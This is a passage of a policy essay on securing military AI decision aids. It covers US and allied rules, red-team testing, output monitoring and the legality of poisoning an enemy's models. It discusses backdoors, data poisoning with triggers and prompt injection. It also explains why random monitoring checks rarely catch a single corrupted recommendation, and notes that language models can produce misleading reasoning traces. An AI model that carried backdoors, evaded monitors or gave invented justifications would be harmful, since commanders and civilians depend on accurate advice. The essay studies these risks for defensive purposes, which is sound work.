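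Danks gives reasons why showing people the evidence behind each conclusion may fail as a remedy. Some sensors process data on board and send only what looks unusual, so the original image may no longer exist when someone wants to check it. Even if it does exist, there may be no time to look. Software that must always provide explanations may also perform worse. The European Leadership Network notes a similar trade-off, in which making AI more resistant to failure often reduces its performance and can create other weaknesses.

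Both sides are right about different parts of an attack. Attackers usually get in by familiar means, such as a stolen password, a bribed supplier or a false report. RYAN also shows that a government can frighten itself with a misleading computer model that uses no modern AI. The new problem is that a learned model can make errors no person would make, for reasons even its developers may not find. This weakens the case for Kunertova's view that disciplined cyber security can keep the risk manageable. Security staff look for intruders, but an enemy can mislead a model without breaking into a network.

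The distinction could affect how a government responds. States have long tolerated a good deal of foreign spying in their computers, and they may show similar restraint if they regard tampering with a model as another form of spying. They might show less restraint if the model helps to warn of a nuclear attack, since the intruder may be trying to make them miss one.

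## Rules and testing for AI decision aids

In the United States, the strictest rules on testing military AI apply to weapons that can act on their own. A decision-support system only gives advice, so it falls outside most of these rules, although other laws and orders apply to it in general terms.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its main rule on autonomous weapons, in November 2012 and last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The official text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions "in weapon systems" and aims to make failures rarer and less harmful. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that still lacks a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate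 Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive leaves out programs that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action. In their view, policymakers have neglected these programs because they assume that advice preserves human judgement. A drone that chooses a truck and attacks it should have passed a review under the directive. If Maven recommends the same truck and a captain approves it, the directive on their reading requires no review of Maven, even if the same poisoned image model was used in both choices.

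The boundary between decision aids and weapons is less clear in practice, because Maven can send a fire order straight to the artillery. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole software kill chain as a weapon system. That would cover systems like Maven, but someone would have to decide what counts as part of the weapon, since a targeting plan also depends on fuel records and weather data.

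On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), does not specifically tell the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision aids. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security, and there seems to have been no public announcement by early December.

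The rest of the memorandum does apply to decision aids, because it covers all AI in national security. Agencies must test their systems to protect integrity and availability, and must ensure that no adversary or company can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system that troops depend on. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" to include recovery from adversarial attacks. It gave officials until early October to submit standard test methods and a strategy for baseline security.

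No outsider can enforce these duties in court. Nguyen and Horowitz point out that the memorandum places accountability within the military chain of command, not with external regulators. A programme manager who skips a test therefore answers to superiors who may want the tool quickly. As of December 2026, decision aids fall under these general duties and the law of armed conflict, but no public American rule appears to specify which attacks an aid must withstand before a commander relies on it. The memorandum provides for a classified annex, which may be more specific.

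### The case for speed

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy called for "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The administration argues that competitors are already using military AI while American bureaucracy has kept good tools from the troops. The Pentagon also expects war to speed up. In its April 2026 revision of its doctrine on choosing targets, it anticipates a move from people initiating actions to AI initiating them while people monitor, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, whose report NDTV carried, that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

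There are serious reasons to adopt decision aids quickly. Delay leaves staffs with older systems that also fail, and the analyst's note missed before the Minab school strike shows the harm that poorly connected databases can cause. But the argument for speed conflates how fast the Pentagon adopts software with how fast a commander can decide. A three-month test delays adoption by three months without adding to the time a commander needs once the tool is in use.

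A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six tenets for responsible AI, including verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of AI projects for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, told NPR that the memo is "not a department instruction". The review, published on 14 October 2026, covered ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most teams had at least begun to follow the tenets. But officials on four projects said their requirements did not align with the tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, KJZZ reports. Ten projects are too few to generalise from, and some were at an early stage.

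The Responsible AI Division is short of the staff who should help. It had filled three of its ten posts by February, and its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *GAO*, which draws on Defense News. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. Of 64 planned efforts to put the tenets into practice, 29 were unfinished in April 2026.

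The Pentagon also proposed cutting the budget of its operational test office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. This office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, judges whether equipment works in realistic conditions. A decision aid's developers can measure its accuracy, but they have less reason than an independent tester to look for ways an enemy might ruin it.

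### What Congress has passed and what is pending

The 2026 defence authorisation act, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025, bars the Pentagon from buying or using AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The ban reduces the risk of a hostile supplier inserting a backdoor and adds little delay, but it would not stop planted text from entering an American model through the public web.

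According to LawAI, the act also provides for a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models, and for physical and cyber security requirements in AI purchases. A cross-functional team in the Pentagon is to write the assessment framework, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways want Congress to pay for more testing until it is ready. The framework is the part of the act most likely to produce a common test for decision aids, but its value against attacks will depend on whether the team includes simulated attacks in the test.

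The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June 2026, in its draft of the 2027 act. Systems would have to let people supervise them, intervene and return to manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind each target. The test office would check that they work "against adaptive adversaries", and a central repository would collect failures and near misses. The text largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. According to their summary, the Office of Senator Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026), the bill requires operators to be able to deactivate "any deployed AI-enabled system", which is broad enough to include Maven.

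The Senate draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not forbid using AI for nuclear targeting, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have banned. Neither ban would address the risk that a president orders a launch because of a false warning from a corrupted system.

Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced a bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for five years after enactment. The bill exempts missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 act includes a framework for rapidly deploying AI models and an update to policy on AI-enabled systems.

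None of these proposals was law in early December. In mid-November, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the future of the 2027 act as uncertain, when Congress still had to negotiate and pass it. If the act fails, the proposals may return soon. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

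### Accountability and a second source

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the updated directive to make one named person in the chain of command accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Naming an officer doesn't detect an attack, but it gives that officer a reason to ask where a target came from, which may expose a planted report or an altered map entry. A real check takes longer than recording a name, however. American forces struck roughly 340 targets a day in Iran. One officer who spent five minutes on each would need about 28 hours to check a single day's targets. The officer also needs a way to find the error. Reprimanding a Patriot officer, as an Army board wanted to do in 2003, would not have given the next officer more accurate information about the aircraft overhead.

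Rosen and Anderson-Samways also propose that operators review each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle, and that the system keep logs and readable traces of its reasoning. Logs take almost no time during an operation and let investigators reconstruct an integrity attack, but usually only after the first bad strike. Reasoning traces are a weaker safeguard because language models can invent justifications that fit what the user expects, as Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI for Military Decision-Making*.

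The House bill's second-source rule would catch more. An analyst who looks at the original photograph could notice evasion, a backdoor or a poisoned classifier, because these attacks either leave the picture looking the same to a person or change it in ways that don't fool one. If each check took half an hour, 340 targets a day would need 170 hours of work, or about 22 analysts on eight-hour shifts. With the analysts working in parallel, each target would wait half an hour, which is tolerable for a bridge but often too long for a mobile launcher about to drive away.

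Information that appears to come from a non-AI source can still be false, however. The phantom warships appeared in a feed that involved no AI, and a chatbot's report passed for an analyst's before the near-boarding of the Chinese ship. The rule would therefore also need to require a second source with a separate origin.

### Buying and testing

Acquisition standards apply earlier, before an aid reaches a headquarters. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose a Pentagon-wide framework under which suppliers would have to show that their systems resist manipulation and follow operators' intent, and disclose any limits on how far people can interpret them. Such standards could catch poisoned training data and backdoors if suppliers open their data and models to inspection. They would also delay delivery, which conflicts with the memorandum's instruction to bring in the newest models rapidly from several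 suppliers, and some companies may decline to bid. A separate GAO review found that the Pentagon was among the agencies that had yet to collect lessons from their AI purchases systematically, so one office may buy a system with a weakness that another has already discovered.

The memorandum's ban on secret changes to a model would help stop a supplier, or an intruder in the supplier's network, from altering an aid unnoticed. But it could also delay urgent repairs after an attack, because these change the model too, so the government will need a way to approve them within hours.

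In adversarial testing, a red team attacks the aid before an enemy does. This is the most direct protection against evasion, prompt injection and false inputs, and the team can also test availability by overloading the system. The team is much less likely to find a backdoor, because it would have to guess the trigger. Pentagon research under GARD and SABER has built tools and teams for this, though mostly for sensors and vehicles. The June memorandum adds a plan for a national-security test range, if Congress funds it, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways want simulated ranges where testers can put decision aids under time pressure.

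Planning software is harder to test than image recognition because few plans have a known right answer, whereas a tester can check whether a photograph shows a tank. Probasco and colleagues cite research finding that few military models of tactics or operations have ever been adequately validated, except those based on physics. Drinkall proposes using the simulated crises as a standard test of language models before deployment, which would partly address this problem. The simulations were not designed to detect attacks, but a tester could run them with clean reports and again with planted ones. A large change in the model's responses would show that it is easy to manipulate, even if nobody knew which plan was best.

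Decision aids need testing after fielding as well as before, because the aid, the enemy and the surroundings all change. In an example from Probasco and colleagues, a model trained on pictures of flooded buildings in Houston may do badly on floods in Germany. An enemy who moves the fighting to unfamiliar ground may gain some of the effect of an attack without touching the model. Retesting every update would catch some of these failures, but if the software changes every 90 days, a 30-day test would leave each version only 60 days in use. A short set of fixed tests for each update, with a longer red-team exercise once or twice a year, seems more realistic.

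### Monitoring and fallback

Monitoring means checking an aid's output while people use it, and it is mainly useful against integrity attacks. Suppose an enemy has corrupted 1 percent of recommendations and analysts thoroughly check 50 chosen at random each day. They have about a 40 percent chance of finding a corrupted one on the first day and about 97 percent within a week. If the enemy corrupts only one of the 340 recommendations made that day, the chance that analysts check it is about 15 percent. Random checks don't delay the other decisions, so they are an easy safeguard against widespread corruption, but a commander should not count on them to catch a corrupted recommendation about a single vital target.

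The Senate draft's incident repository would help detect attacks spread so thinly that no single unit would notice them. Three brigades might each dismiss one strange label as a glitch, while an analyst who saw all three could find the mark that the mislabeled vehicles shared. The repository would need to hold the original inputs as well as a description of each failure, which would take some staff time after each incident. It would also need strong security, because an attacker with access could learn whether a poisoning had worked.

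Fallback procedures limit the damage from an availability attack, but they help against an integrity attack only once someone suspects it. Their main drawback is the time they take in peacetime, since a headquarters has to practise planning without the aid and hand-written plans take longer.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology's 2025 recommendations, by Probasco and colleagues, combine several of these ideas. A commander would first set when, where and under what conditions a unit may use an aid, and withdraw permission if those conditions change. The Navy already lets its Close-In Weapon System, a ship's last-ditch defensive gun, fire autonomously only under strict conditions. Such conditions could limit the harm from spoofing, for example by barring strikes based on ship-tracking data after reports of false tracks. Changing these limits takes little time, but a commander may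 have to give up the aid's speed when the fighting is heaviest.

Operators would train on the aid's limits and, if their work involved lethal force, pass an examination. This should help them catch some crude false inputs, though experience with Patriot crews suggests that trained people mostly recognise the failures they have practised. Units would also go through repeated certification and share performance figures with data scientists. That could reveal a gradual loss of accuracy from poisoned data, but it would take units away from other work for days.

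Each unit would have a Responsible AI officer to report mishaps and spread warnings, much as flight safety officers do. Units would also document software flaws and users' mistakes. Neither measure slows a decision in progress. They could reveal repeated attacks across units if someone higher up reads the reports, which a division with three of its ten posts filled would struggle to do. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that all their recommendations concern people and organisations. They regard people as the last line of defence, so the plan depends on the human checks that failed in several of the cases above.

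### Allied and international texts

British rules are broader than Directive 3000.09. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires AI-enabled systems to be reliable, robust and secure. JSP 936, a 2024 directive, applies to AI across defence, including programs that advise commanders as well as those that fire weapons. NATO's 2021 AI strategy is more explicit about sabotage. Its published summary commits allies to protect their AI from "interference, manipulation, or sabotage" and suggests security audits and stress tests. This commitment is not a minimum standard, however, and each ally still tests its own systems.

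International texts have concentrated on autonomous weapons, for which states still have no agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service. But the US-led 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy also counts decision-support systems as military AI. Under it, states should test systems throughout their life, guard against automation bias and keep the ability to switch systems off. These safeguards mainly address unintended behaviour, though they would also make some attacks harder. The declaration is not binding and has no specific rule against corrupting another state's decision aid.

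### Whether a state may poison an enemy's data

The law of armed conflict allows ruses, which mislead an enemy without breaking another rule. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its law-of-war manual also permits ruses. On this reasoning, corrupting a model so that it overlooks tanks is a modern form of camouflage, because neither side has a right to an accurate picture of the other's tanks.

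A ruse becomes perfidy, which the protocol forbids, when it abuses the legal protection of civilians, medical staff and others to kill, injure or capture an opponent. Poisoning a model so that it labels missile launchers as ambulances would come close to perfidy if the launchers then attacked. Labelling them as farm lorries raises a similar question, because civilian vehicles are protected too. Lawyers would have to decide whether deceiving a program counts as deceiving the officer who relies on it.

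In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that American intelligence agencies should poison the AI of countries such as China and Russia before a war, as covert action. American law requires the president to approve such an operation and notify Congress. The law of armed conflict does not formally apply in peacetime, but Conti would use its principles as a guide. Distinction would confine the poisoning to military systems, and necessity would require a concrete military advantage. Proportionality would require planners to avoid excessive harm to civilians by choosing triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations.

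The objection is that the poisoner can foresee the civilian harm even though the enemy fires the missile. Suppose an army's software examines 5,000 civilian vehicles a day and wrongly marks 0.1 percent of them as military. If poisoning raises the rate to 0.3 percent, ten more civilian vehicles a day will appear on a target list. The army still has a duty to verify its targets, but the poisoner has made that harder and knew that some mistakes would probably get through. Conti accepts that a poisoned system could cause destruction, that an enemy might keep using it anyway, and that the enemy could then blame the United States for civilian deaths.

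The argument depends largely on whether a trigger can confine the damage. A trigger did so in the language models of Souly and colleagues, which helps Conti's case, but not in the vehicle-recognition models that Liezenga and colleagues poisoned. Neither team tested a trigger in war, and someone who poisoned a foreign military's model could not run the tests that would show how it behaves.

The ethics of poisoning a model also depend on the purpose. Training a model to miss launchers is easier to justify than training it to report false ones, because a false report may lead the enemy to attack someone's lorry or house. Hiding a real launcher can also cause harm, since an army that cannot find it may bomb the whole wood where it is hidden. Anyone who poisons a model in peacetime must judge these risks years before the war, without knowing where the enemy will use the model or who will be living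 there.
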